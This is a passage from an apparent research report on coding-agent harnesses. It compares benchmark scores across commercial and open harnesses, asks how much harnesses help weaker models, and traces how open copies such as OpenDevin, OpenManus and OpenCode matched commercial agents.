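| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 26% (SWE-bench leaderboard), 33.6% (Vals AI) |

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined OpenAI's scores, for which the company hadn't published the harness or most of the tools. In the public logs of gpt-oss-120b running in mini-SWE-agent, Mavrin found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool that mini-SWE-agent doesn't have. `apply_patch` is the editing tool in Codex, and the model had evidently learned to use it in training, though the calls looked like hallucinations.

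To work out which other tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b expected, Mavrin then gave it typical requests without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. The calls pointed to a command runner and a small set of tools for listing folders, searching, opening files and editing. When asked, the model also described more than 170 tools, but most were inventions that it never called. The model didn't call the tools reliably when their definitions were in the "developer" message, where OpenAI's documentation puts them, but did so once Mavrin moved them to the system message.

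Mavrin added these tools to a modified mini-SWE-agent that read and wrote OpenAI's special message format without converting it to the more common one. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b then solved 60.4% of the tasks, compared with the 60.7% OpenAI had published. With medium effort, it solved 53.3%, compared with OpenAI's 53.2%.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's scores were real and that a suitable harness can reproduce them. It doesn't show exactly how much an ordinary harness lowers scores, because Mavrin didn't run gpt-oss-20b in one and assumed it would score no higher there than gpt-oss-120b's 26%. Mavrin also didn't test gpt-oss-120b in the new harness, so it is plausible but untested that the harness explains that model's whole 36-point gap. In the high-effort test, Mavrin restarted runs that overflowed the context window until they finished, which gave some tasks extra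 attempts.

The Devstral gaps are harder to explain because Mistral's announcement doesn't describe the harness or the number of attempts behind its scores. It recommends using particular settings and following the practices of Mistral's own harness, Vibe, so tuning may account for some of the difference.

### How both findings can be true

Vats and Golev compared general-purpose harnesses with one another, whereas a model developer's published score may come from a harness and settings that the developer chose for that model. The SWE-bench developers say they don't tune mini-SWE-agent for higher scores.

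Comparing general-purpose harnesses can't reveal a handicap they all share. gpt-oss-120b is probably an example. In Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, it scored 37.6% in Claude Code and 32.6% in OpenCode. Those scores differ by only 5 points, but both are about 25 points or more below OpenAI's figure.

The effect of switching harnesses also depends on how narrowly the developer trained the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Alibaba and MiniMax now train their models across many harnesses, which should reduce such losses. gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and newer open-weight models may not have the same problem.

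The choice of harness can matter more when the model's context window is small. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that context management helps most in that case. Arjmandi describes another experiment in which shortening old tool results roughly doubled one measure of success in a small window but did almost nothing in a large one. Harness comparisons that give every model a large window won't show this effect. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Vats and Golev cite two Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.5 in which one harness used 65 times as many input tokens as the other but scored lower, 52.1% against 57.8%.

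Small samples can also make a harness look better or worse than it is, but they probably don't explain every large gap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. The scores come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, so settings may differ. Still, a gap of almost 16 points suggests that a company's own harness can sometimes help its model substantially.

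### Do updates make a harness better?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether harness engineering steadily raises pass rates, which would leave anyone with an old copy behind. They kept the model fixed and had 35 successive releases of Qwen Code each attempt the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest had the highest score. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt had grown by about 8% and the model took 18% more turns, and the two increases compound.

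Individual updates could change token use substantially. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens to solve the same share of tasks. It had rewritten search tools and presented tool output to the model differently. An earlier update fixed the code that condenses long conversations, and token use fell by 26% with little change in the pass rate. The changes that increased token use had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs correctly but not how well the agent works.

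Evidence that particular updates changed the pass rate is weaker. The pass rate rose from 27% to 34% between versions 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that a five-line change to the model's sampling settings may have helped. But two runs of the same release gave different results on about 12% of tasks. By a rough calculation, that much variation could produce a difference of up to seven points between two releases by chance, so one jump of that size among 34 transitions isn't surprising. The study also covers only one harness and one model, and a newer model might make better use of the later features.

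### What someone loses without a commercial harness

For programming tasks like these, a low-resource actor probably loses little from its choice of harness. Claude Opus 5.5 offers a direct test, because Claude Code should have its greatest advantage with that model. Of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points. Liu and Han also tried Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and then in versions without the editing tools or without the command line. Each time, it came within one task of its usual result.

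Vals AI recorded lower scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' own harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude solved 88.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The developers' harnesses cost less per task, at $0.67 instead of $1.92 for Claude and $0.65 instead of $1.36 for GPT-5.5. They also finished several times faster, so the models may have used less reasoning effort in them, which would account for some of the difference in both score and cost.

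Savings like these don't carry over reliably to other models. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and Claude Code didn't solve detectably more tasks. One reason for the higher cost is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while OpenCode sends 7,000.

The greater danger for a low-resource actor is an open harness that doesn't suit the model, where the loss can exceed 30 points. Mavrin's repair shows that one person can fix such a mismatch without the developer's harness, and others can use the code once it is public.

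These conclusions apply mainly to fixing bugs and other short, well-defined jobs. Only three of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a human programmer more than four hours. A commercial harness may help more on projects that last for days, where the agent has to keep track of earlier work and recover from its own mistakes, but none of these comparisons tests that.

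## Whether weaker models gain less from a harness than stronger ones

On short programming tasks, capable models do about equally well in commercial and open harnesses. But a low-resource actor may have to use a weaker model, and there are two opposing views on how much a harness helps weaker models.

On the threshold view, a model must be able to follow instructions, write valid tool calls and recover from errors before a harness can help. Below that level, extra tools and instructions only give the model more to get wrong. On the compensation view, a harness does work that a weak model can't do itself, such as keeping track of a plan or noticing that the model keeps repeating a failed command. A strong model does much of this work unaided, so weak models should gain the most.

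Each view is right about some kinds of help. Weak models benefit from reminders, tools they already know how to use, and rules that stop them getting stuck. But they often fail to follow longer procedures or review their own work.

The threshold view is the older one. AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark, tested language models in eight interactive environments, and *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) cites it as showing large gaps between the leading models and open ones. Yang and colleagues' poor results with Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent fit the same pattern. But a low score in one harness doesn't show that the harness failed to help, because the model might have done worse without it. Testing either view requires running each model with and without the harness.

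### Three measures of uplift

Suppose a model's pass rate is *b* before a change to the harness and *h* after it, both written as fractions. There are three common ways to express the uplift:

- in points: *h* − *b*
- in proportion to the starting score: (*h* − *b*) / *b*
- as the share of remaining errors removed: (*h* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Measuring gains relative to the original score tends to favour weak models, while measuring the share of failures removed tends to favour strong ones. For example, rises from 10% to 20% and from 80% to 90% are both gains of 10 points. The first doubles the score but removes 11% of the failures, while the second increases the score by an eighth but removes half of the failures.

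Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, provide a good example. They built a harness that improves using records of its own runs. Starting from a minimal setup, a controller tried changes to six parts of the harness, including the prompt, the tools, the memory and the order of model calls. It recorded which part seemed responsible for each failure. When the finished harness receives a new task, it looks up similar past successes and failures and adjusts its settings to suit. Huang and colleagues developed it with GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, then ran six other models in it without repeating the search:

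| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain relative to starting score | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 | 12% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 | 14% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 | 10% | 11% |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 | 19% | 15% |
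| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 | 33% | 17% |

All seven models improved, including three open-weight Chinese models that weren't used in the search. But the starting score alone doesn't predict the gain. GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50%, and GLM-5 gained six times as much. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger or better-tuned starting setup may have left GPT-4.1 less room to improve, but the equal starting scores left both models the same room. A supporter of the threshold view could argue that GPT-4.1, the older model, was less able to use the harness, but the study doesn't test this.

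Among the other models, whether weaker ones gain more depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3.2, which started lowest, gained more than GPT-5.3-Codex in points and almost three times as much in proportion to its starting score, but the harness eliminated nearly twice as large a share of GPT-5.3-Codex's errors. Points are the most useful measure for deciding whether to adopt a harness, because they show how many more tasks in a hundred the agent will solve.

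The test set had only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points. GLM-5's gain and GPT-4.1's differ by only three and a half tasks, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The table is reasonable evidence that a harness tuned with one model can help others, but weak evidence about which models it helps most.

### Harnesses written by stronger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme form of compensation, in which a strong model writes a harness for a weaker one. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people in short texts believe or want, most with two or three possible answers. The strong model saw 195 of these questions with their answers, wrote a harness, tested it on those questions and revised it. The researchers then ran the weaker model in the finished harness on all 3,900 questions, without changing the model's weights.

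GPT-5.4-mini answered 49% of the questions correctly without a harness. It averaged 76% across 57 harnesses and reached 91% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness, so a good harness helped more than a bigger model on these questions. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own harness, its score rose by 17 to 22 points.

Five of the strong models also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%. It gained 11 points on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 with harnesses from the same five models. The harnesses removed similar shares of each model's errors, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini. The weaker model gained more mainly because it had more errors to fix, so its larger gain doesn't clearly support the compensation view. Harnesses could also lower scores where a model was already good. Gemini fell from 98% to 96% on a set of questions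 about several people's goals and beliefs.

Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law" in which models that get more wrong at the start gain more, with a correlation of 0.75. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a low starting score increases both the room for improvement and the calculated gain. The two would tend to rise together even if starting scores had no influence on final ones.

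A larger problem is that some harnesses left little or no reasoning to the model. In the best run, ordinary code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without relying on GPT-5.4-mini to reason. In a run with a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7, they answered every question and scored 88%, so using a different model would not have changed the score. Code could do this because many of the questions follow patterns. For example, one of the four question sets asks what a person will believe or do after something changes, and the answer depends on whether that person saw the change. The text often states whether they did, so a program can search for that statement.

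Open-ended agent work rarely allows this. The writer of a harness could add a rule that fixes the Django username bug only if they already knew about the bug. An agent working on real software gets a different problem each time, without a set of similar solved examples, and has to write new code instead of choosing between a few answers. Even on Qian and colleagues' questions, the harnesses did worse when the reasoning was harder to turn into rules. On one set, the accuracy of the eight best harnesses fell from almost 100% on the simplest questions to 70% on those with four levels of nested belief (what one person thinks another thinks, and so on). The study therefore shows that a strong model can move predictable work into code that a weaker model's user can run cheaply, but not that a harness can make a weak model a good programmer.

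### Planning, tools and context management

Studies of complete harnesses can't separate the kinds of help inside them. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, researchers built a harness with a fixed loop and switched its parts on and off. They ran it with three sizes of Nemotron 3, NVIDIA's family of open-weight models, and with Mistral Medium 3.5. These are the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified without and with each kind of help:

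| Help added | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13.6% → 25.2% | 46.6% → 44.0% | 67.8% → 65.8% | 69.0% → 68.6% |
| Tools for files and searches | 10.2% → 25.2% | 42.4% → 44.0% | 69.4% → 65.8% | 45.4% → 68.6% |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | 9.4% → 21.2% | 11.4% → 42.2% | 6.4% → 55.6% | 12.6% → 63.8% |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | 24.8% → 25.2% | 40.2% → 44.0% | 59.8% → 65.8% | 67.4% → 68.6% |

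**Planning.** The harness instructs the model to write a plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and adds the current version to every prompt. Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score. Its median run went from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% to 28%. The extra work raised the cost per task from 2 cents to 9.

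The three larger models solved slightly fewer tasks with planning, though none of these differences was statistically significant. For Nemotron 550B and Mistral, planning mainly saved money, cutting the cost per task by about 30%, largely because they used fewer turns to recheck code they had already fixed. These results support the compensation view, because planning supplied persistence that the smallest model lacked.

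The smallest model gained 15 points when it had a fuller set of tools for reading, searching and editing files instead of a bare command line. Nemotron 550B lost 3.6 points with the same tools and cost twice as much to run, because the tools split up steps that it could combine in one command.

This also looks like compensation, but some of the effect came from a mismatch between model and harness. When the smallest model had only a command line, it often called file tools it didn't have, much as gpt-oss-120b called `apply_patch` in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such calls. A strong model can depend on tools too. Mistral scored about as well as Nemotron 550B when both had the full set, but dropped 23 points without it, and a third of its command-line runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where the work suits a command line better, Mistral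 scored slightly higher without the extra tools. A model's training and the type of task therefore seem to matter more here than its overall strength.

Without **context management**, a run ended when it filled the context window. With it, the harness first replaced old tool outputs with short notes and then, if necessary, summarised the oldest part of the history. With the small window, the two strongest models gained about 50 points and the weakest gained 12. The weakest model could also keep working past the limit, but it still failed most of the tasks. With the large window, which few runs filled, no model gained more than 6 points.

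A model's starting score can also mislead. With a small context window and no context management, Nemotron 550B scored lower than Nemotron 30B, although it is clearly the better model. Ranking the three Nemotron models by those scores would lead readers to conclude that the weakest had gained most.

The harness had an option to store the tool outputs it removed and let the model retrieve them, but this did little for any model. The stronger models almost never retrieved any. Nemotron 30B did so most often, about four times per task in one Terminal-Bench setting, and solved slightly fewer tasks than when the outputs were permanently deleted.

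The researchers ran each setting only once per task, and they tested planning and tools only in the large window. The large differences on SWE-bench Verified are convincing, but many of the differences on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks could be due to chance.

### Instructions that weak models don't follow

Skills, text files that explain how to do a kind of task, are a different sort of help because the model has to open them and act on them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from records of earlier runs and measured how much other models gained from them.

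On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models gained the most. Qwen3-235B rose 19.3 points from 20.7%, and gpt-oss-120b rose 15.8 points from 26.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained only 2.6 points. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, went from 3.6% to 8.0%, which more than doubled its score but reduced its errors by less than 5%.

Opus had fewer errors to fix, but Qwen3-32B had many. Lin and colleagues looked for the cause on SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests skill use. Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run it identified the right skill but put the request to open it inside a larger action, so the software didn't recognise the request. In another, it opened a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, treated the instructions as a finished script, and stopped when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives.

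Even after opening a skill, Qwen3-32B soon stopped following it. Another model rated how closely each agent kept to the instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after opening a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. This is good evidence for the threshold view, and it shows that the abilities that matter are asking for help in the right format and sticking to instructions over a long run.

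The overall pattern is less clear. On SkillsBench itself, Qwen3-32B and Opus both gained 5.8 points. Each reported gain is the largest of three, one for each writer's set of skills, which makes small gains look larger than they are. Without the skills, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as it does in mini-SWE-agent, far below OpenAI's own figure, so the skills may have partly made up for a harness that didn't suit it.

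Cho tested a simpler form of guidance by giving six models three versions of a prompt for 24 small file-handling tasks. The short version contained little beyond the task itself, the medium version added four steps and a list of the files the model could change, and the strict version had six stages with detailed checks. Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, solved none of the tasks with the short prompt, 58% with the medium one and 4% with the strict one. With the short prompt it had mostly changed the wrong files, so the medium prompt's list of files probably gave it information it couldn't work out for itself. The strict prompt seems to have contained more instructions than the model could follow.

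But size didn't determine the result. Gemma 4 E2B, a similarly small model, solved 92% of the tasks with every prompt, while Llama 3.2 did badly with all three. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96% with the short prompt to 58% with the medium one, because it stopped answering in the required format. Cho ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences mean little.

Asking a weak model to check its own work can worsen its performance, since a model that makes poor decisions is likely to make poor corrections too. *Harness-Zero* (2026) compared a harness made of ordinary code with one in which the model also reviewed and corrected its own steps. With added guidance from earlier runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher with self-review than with the code harness and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4 points higher, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1 point lower and Qwen3.6-35B, the weakest of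 the four, 12 points lower. The Qwen model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and on balance the replacements did harm.

### Small repairs and large projects

The type of task can reverse the pattern. *Beyond the Model* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the oldest very little, the middle ones more, and the newest by only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a threshold followed by diminishing returns.

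The Qwen trend alone isn't strong evidence, because it is a change from 18 extra tasks to 8, and repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much. But older leaderboard results point the same way. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The share of mini-SWE-agent's errors that OpenHands removed also fell, from 29% to 16%, so the smaller room for improvement doesn't fully explain the decline.

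ProgramBench tasks are much larger. The agent has to recreate a whole program by running the original and observing what it does. On a sample of 70 tasks, weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and only the newest models gained consistently. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3.

Hu and colleagues then added individual parts to mini-SWE-agent to see which helped these two models. File tools raised their scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Specialised helper agents, which studied the original program, compared the copy with it and reviewed the result, raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Shortening the context lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details the agent needed later. With all the parts together, Qwen3.7-Max made better use of its time. When it recreated jq, a data-processing tool,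 it ran the original 133 times in mini-SWE-agent, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller harness, it ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%.

Strong models may also gain most on hard tasks outside programming. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a study of five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most from the harness, although the study's author had predicted that better models would depend on it less.

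A higher average can also hide a loss on the hardest tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised harness that raised the overall pass rate but left the agent less able to solve harder problems. The paper also notes that a harness may raise a pass rate just by putting already correct answers into the required format.

### Choosing help for a weak model

Someone with a weak model should start with tools that match its training, a short plan that the harness keeps in the prompt, and rules that the harness applies whether or not the model requests them. Wang and Huang's harness for very small models has one such rule, which blocks repeated calls. When they removed it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and eight of 18 tasks produced no file. Long procedures, optional skills and self-review can wait until the model has shown that it can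 use them. With a strong model, a simple harness is usually enough for small repairs, and specialised helpers are worth trying on large projects. Context management is useful for any model whose runs would otherwise overflow the context window.

Writing this help doesn't necessarily require access to a leading closed model. Lin and colleagues found that skills written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, improved other agents about as much as those written by Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of writing model mattered far more in Qian and colleagues' study, where average gains ranged from 7.5 to 39 points. This is probably because the models in that study had to write code that solved the questions, while a skill only has to give sound advice to the model doing the work.

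No study yet settles whether uplift generally rises or falls with a model's strength. Wang and Huang compared four sizes of small model and concluded that they couldn't tell from their data. A harness that fails with every weak model makes the gap between harnesses appear to grow with size, and tasks that strong models always solve make it appear to shrink. A better test would switch individual parts of a harness on and off across many sizes of one recent model family, with several runs of each, on tasks hard enough that the strongest model still has room to improve. It would also need to cover work other than programming and office tasks, since finding security flaws, for example, may call for different help.

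Even a large gain from a harness can leave a weak model far behind a stronger one. With planning, tools and context management, Nemotron 30B solved 25% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while Nemotron 550B solved 69% with only a command line for working on the code. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 with the skills that helped it least still scored 19 to 35 points higher than Qwen3-235B with the skills that helped it most, on all three of their benchmarks. A low-resource actor who can run a stronger open-weight model will usually gain more from running it than from improving a weak model's harness.

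## Open copies of commercial agents

Someone with a good open-weight model still needs a harness, and companies often keep the code of their newest agents closed. Programmers have responded by building open versions, sometimes getting a first one running within hours of a product's launch. Matching the original's performance takes much longer. Open agents matched Devin's launch score in under a month and that of OpenAI's Deep Research within about eight months. In both cases, the first agents known to have done so weren't the well-known copies.

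### Four things people call clones

- A re-creation imitates what a product visibly does. Its developers have seen the product or a video of it, but not its code. OpenDevin, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research and OpenManus are examples.
- A fork starts from a copy of open code and changes it, as Alibaba did when it turned Gemini CLI into Qwen Code.
- A substitute does the same job as the commercial product but has its own design. OpenCode, an alternative to Claude Code, is one.
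- A wrapper puts a new interface and new tools around the same closed model that the commercial product uses. OpenCode is also a wrapper whenever its user connects it to Claude.

How a copy was made affects what its users get. A fork works from the first day because the original did. A wrapper uses the same model as the original, but the model's developer can cut off access. A re-creation's developers have to guess at everything the original's demonstration didn't show. Rewrites of leaked source code, such as claw-code, are a separate case because their developers could consult the original code.

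### Devin and OpenDevin

Cognition, an American startup, presented Devin in March 2024 as an agent that could do a software engineer's work. The company reported in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) that Devin had solved 79 of 570 SWE-bench tasks, or 13.86%. Of the earlier systems the company listed that weren't told which files to edit, the best had solved 1.96%.

OpenDevin began on March 12, 2024, as a single paragraph promising an open-source Devin. Its founders were Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team, according to *One Year of OpenHands* by Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Neubig offered to have Claude make an interface like Devin's that same night, and soon published one. Xingyao Wang, a PhD student, spent an hour studying the Devin demo video to try to work out the prompts behind it. Robert Brennan, another early contributor, said the video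 had shown everyone which features to build (Hevesi 2024, *OpenHands*).

OpenDevin began with an interface that did nothing, and the agent behind it took longer to build. By July 2024, more than 160 people had contributed to the project, which adapted file-editing tools from SWE-agent and took browser actions from another open project. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that the agent solved 26% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

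That score isn't directly comparable with Devin's, because Lite is easier than the full benchmark. SWE-agent solved 18% of Lite but about 12.5% of the full set. *AutoCodeRover* (2024), which introduced another open agent, includes a better comparison, on the 570 tasks Devin attempted. Devin solved 79, SWE-agent 77 and AutoCodeRover 72, results too close to rank the agents. Yang and colleagues had released SWE-agent before April 10, with a score of 12.29% on the full benchmark, so an open harness caught up with Devin's published result in less than a month.

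SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover were research projects with their own designs, not copies of Devin. OpenDevin probably passed Devin's launch score by July, since it scored 8 points higher than SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite. But it was using a newer model by then, and Cognition may have improved Devin since launch.

OpenDevin's developers lacked Devin's prompts and code, and Cognition didn't disclose which models Devin used. The developers did have evaluation data, because Cognition published its test code and Devin's edits. OpenDevin contributors converted the edits into a format they could analyse.

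### Deep Research in 24 hours

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025. A team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce it. The team's agent wrote its actions as short programs, which needed about 30% fewer steps than JSON tool calls, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*.

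Deep Research and its open copy both attempted the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, reading files and calculation. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* reported that Deep Research scored 67.36% and the copy 55.15%. The gap is about 20 of the 165 questions. The Hugging Face team warned in *Open-source DeepResearch* that a full reproduction would take time.

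The copy ran on OpenAI's o1, while Deep Research used a version of the newer o3. TechCrunch, quoted in a forum thread titled *Open Deep Research* (2025), called o3 the crucial component that this and other copies lacked. Later tests suggest that the explanation is incomplete. *HF Open Deep Research*, a results page from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists GAIA scores for Hugging Face's harness with various models:

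| Model | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 55.8% |
| o3 | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 24.9% |

With the ordinary o3, the harness scored less than half as much as Deep Research. OpenAI had trained Deep Research's version of o3 for web research, which probably explains part of the difference. But o3 also did far worse than the smaller o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored half as much as its predecessor. These results look more like a poor fit between model and harness than a lack of ability. The two open-weight models may have had the same problem, so their scores don't show how well they could have done in a harness that suited them.

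Even with GPT-5, which came out six months after Deep Research, Hugging Face's harness didn't reach OpenAI's original score, but other open projects did. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, compares agents on GAIA as of October 2025. OWL, an open harness, scored 69.1%, MiroFlow 74.5% and JD's own JoyAgent 75.2%.

OWL's lead over Deep Research is about three questions. JoyAgent's is larger, but its harness runs two different agents on each question and has another model choose between their answers. A single agent in a plain ReAct loop scored 71.5%. On GAIA's separate test questions, JoyAgent scored only 67.1%, so its validation score may partly reflect tuning to the validation questions. All three leading projects used Claude models, and the report compares them with OpenAI's score from February, not with Deep Research as it was in October.

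### Manus and OpenManus

The Chinese startup Monica launched Manus, a general-purpose agent, by invitation only (Liu, *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research*, March 6, 2025). Five developers from MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, responded with OpenManus, which needed no invitation. The OpenManus team says it had a prototype within three hours.

The three hours involved little new work, because OpenManus relied on two existing tools for controlling a computer and a browser, and used GPT-4o as its default model. Manus had been built in a similar way. Its chief researcher, Yichao Ji, confirmed that it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Qwen models that the company had trained further, and said Manus wouldn't exist without open source. Manus also used the same browser tool as OpenManus, Browser Use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude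 Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025).

Users of Manus dealt only with an "executor" agent. A planner and a "knowledge" agent worked out of sight, and the executor had no access to their internal details. People copying Manus could see its tools and results but not this division of labour. They also lacked the specially trained Qwen models and the company's hosted environment for running tasks.

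Nobody seems to have measured how much this mattered. Monica reported that Manus scored 86.5% on the easiest level of GAIA and 70.1% on the middle level, compared with 74.3% and 69.1% for OpenAI. eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* repeats these figures. The OpenManus team's project description included a demonstration video but no benchmark score. OpenManus therefore shows that five people can build something resembling a commercial agent in an afternoon, but it doesn't show that the result works as well.

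### Claude Code and OpenCode

A forum user, moozilla, posted a summary, generated by Google's Gemini from posts and a video, that traces OpenCode to TermAI, a program by Kujtim Hoxha. Two other developers, Dax Raad and a colleague named Adam, joined him, and they renamed the program OpenCode. Charm, the company whose open-source libraries Hoxha had used, then hired him and took over the project. After a dispute, Raad and Adam kept the name for their own version, which a reply in the same forum describes as written from scratch, and Charm's version became Crush.

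Claude Code influenced opencode, though opencode was not modelled on it. In an interview summarised by daily.dev, Raad said Claude Code was the first AI tool his team kept using. The opencode developers describe their program as "very similar to Claude Code in terms of capability", but open source and not tied to one model provider.

Later tests support the claim about capability, at least for fixing bugs. Liu and Han found little difference between OpenCode and Claude Code when both used Claude Opus 5.5. Those tests date from 2026, so they don't show when OpenCode caught up. OpenCode also didn't have to replace the most important part of Claude Code, the model, because its users could connect it to the same Claude models.

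### Time to copy and time to parity

| Product | Open copy | Time to a first version | When open agents matched the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024 | OpenDevin | About a night for a mock interface | SWE-agent did in under a month |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Open Deep Research | 24 hours | Other projects did by October 2025 |
| Manus, March 2025 | OpenManus | 3 hours | Unknown |
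| Claude Code, February 2025 | OpenCode | Unclear | By 2026, using the same Claude model |

The build times come from the developers, who had a strong incentive to advertise speed, and they measure different things. Neubig's interface had no agent behind it, while Hugging Face's agent could already answer more than half of the GAIA questions. The times to parity aren't uniform either, because they depend on when someone ran a test. They also compare open agents with a score from the product's launch, even if the company has improved the product since.

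Open agents caught up partly because of newer models. In November 2024, Neubig and Wang reported in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* that their agent, by then renamed OpenHands, had reached 41.7% on SWE-bench Lite, up from 26% in July. They had switched to a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed how the model called tools and made it easier for the agent to move between folders. They didn't test these changes separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the harness.

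### Why copying is quick

People can learn much of a commercial agent's design by watching it work. Devin's demonstration showed a chat window beside a command line, a code editor and a browser, so viewers could see what tools the agent had. Users of an agent can also see the order in which it searches, edits and tests.

An agent's core loop can also be short. Wang and colleagues print an example agent of about two dozen lines, which relies on the OpenDevin platform for the code that carries out its actions. *Introducing Delvin* (Pesant, 2024) describes an agent that the software company Opper built during a "hack week". Its code was very simple, but it solved 23% of SWE-bench Lite, close to OpenDevin's score at the time.

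Most of a copied agent's skill comes from the model, which the people copying it can rent or download. The same version of OpenDevin's agent solved 6.3% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o mini, 22% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. JoyAgent scored 55.8% on GAIA with GPT-4.1 and 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Finally, agents can write much of the code for these copies. Neubig used Claude for the OpenDevin interface in March 2024, when the best agents solved about one in seven SWE-bench tasks. Models now solve more than nine in ten tasks in the easier Verified set, so they should be able to do far more of the work.

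### What the makers keep

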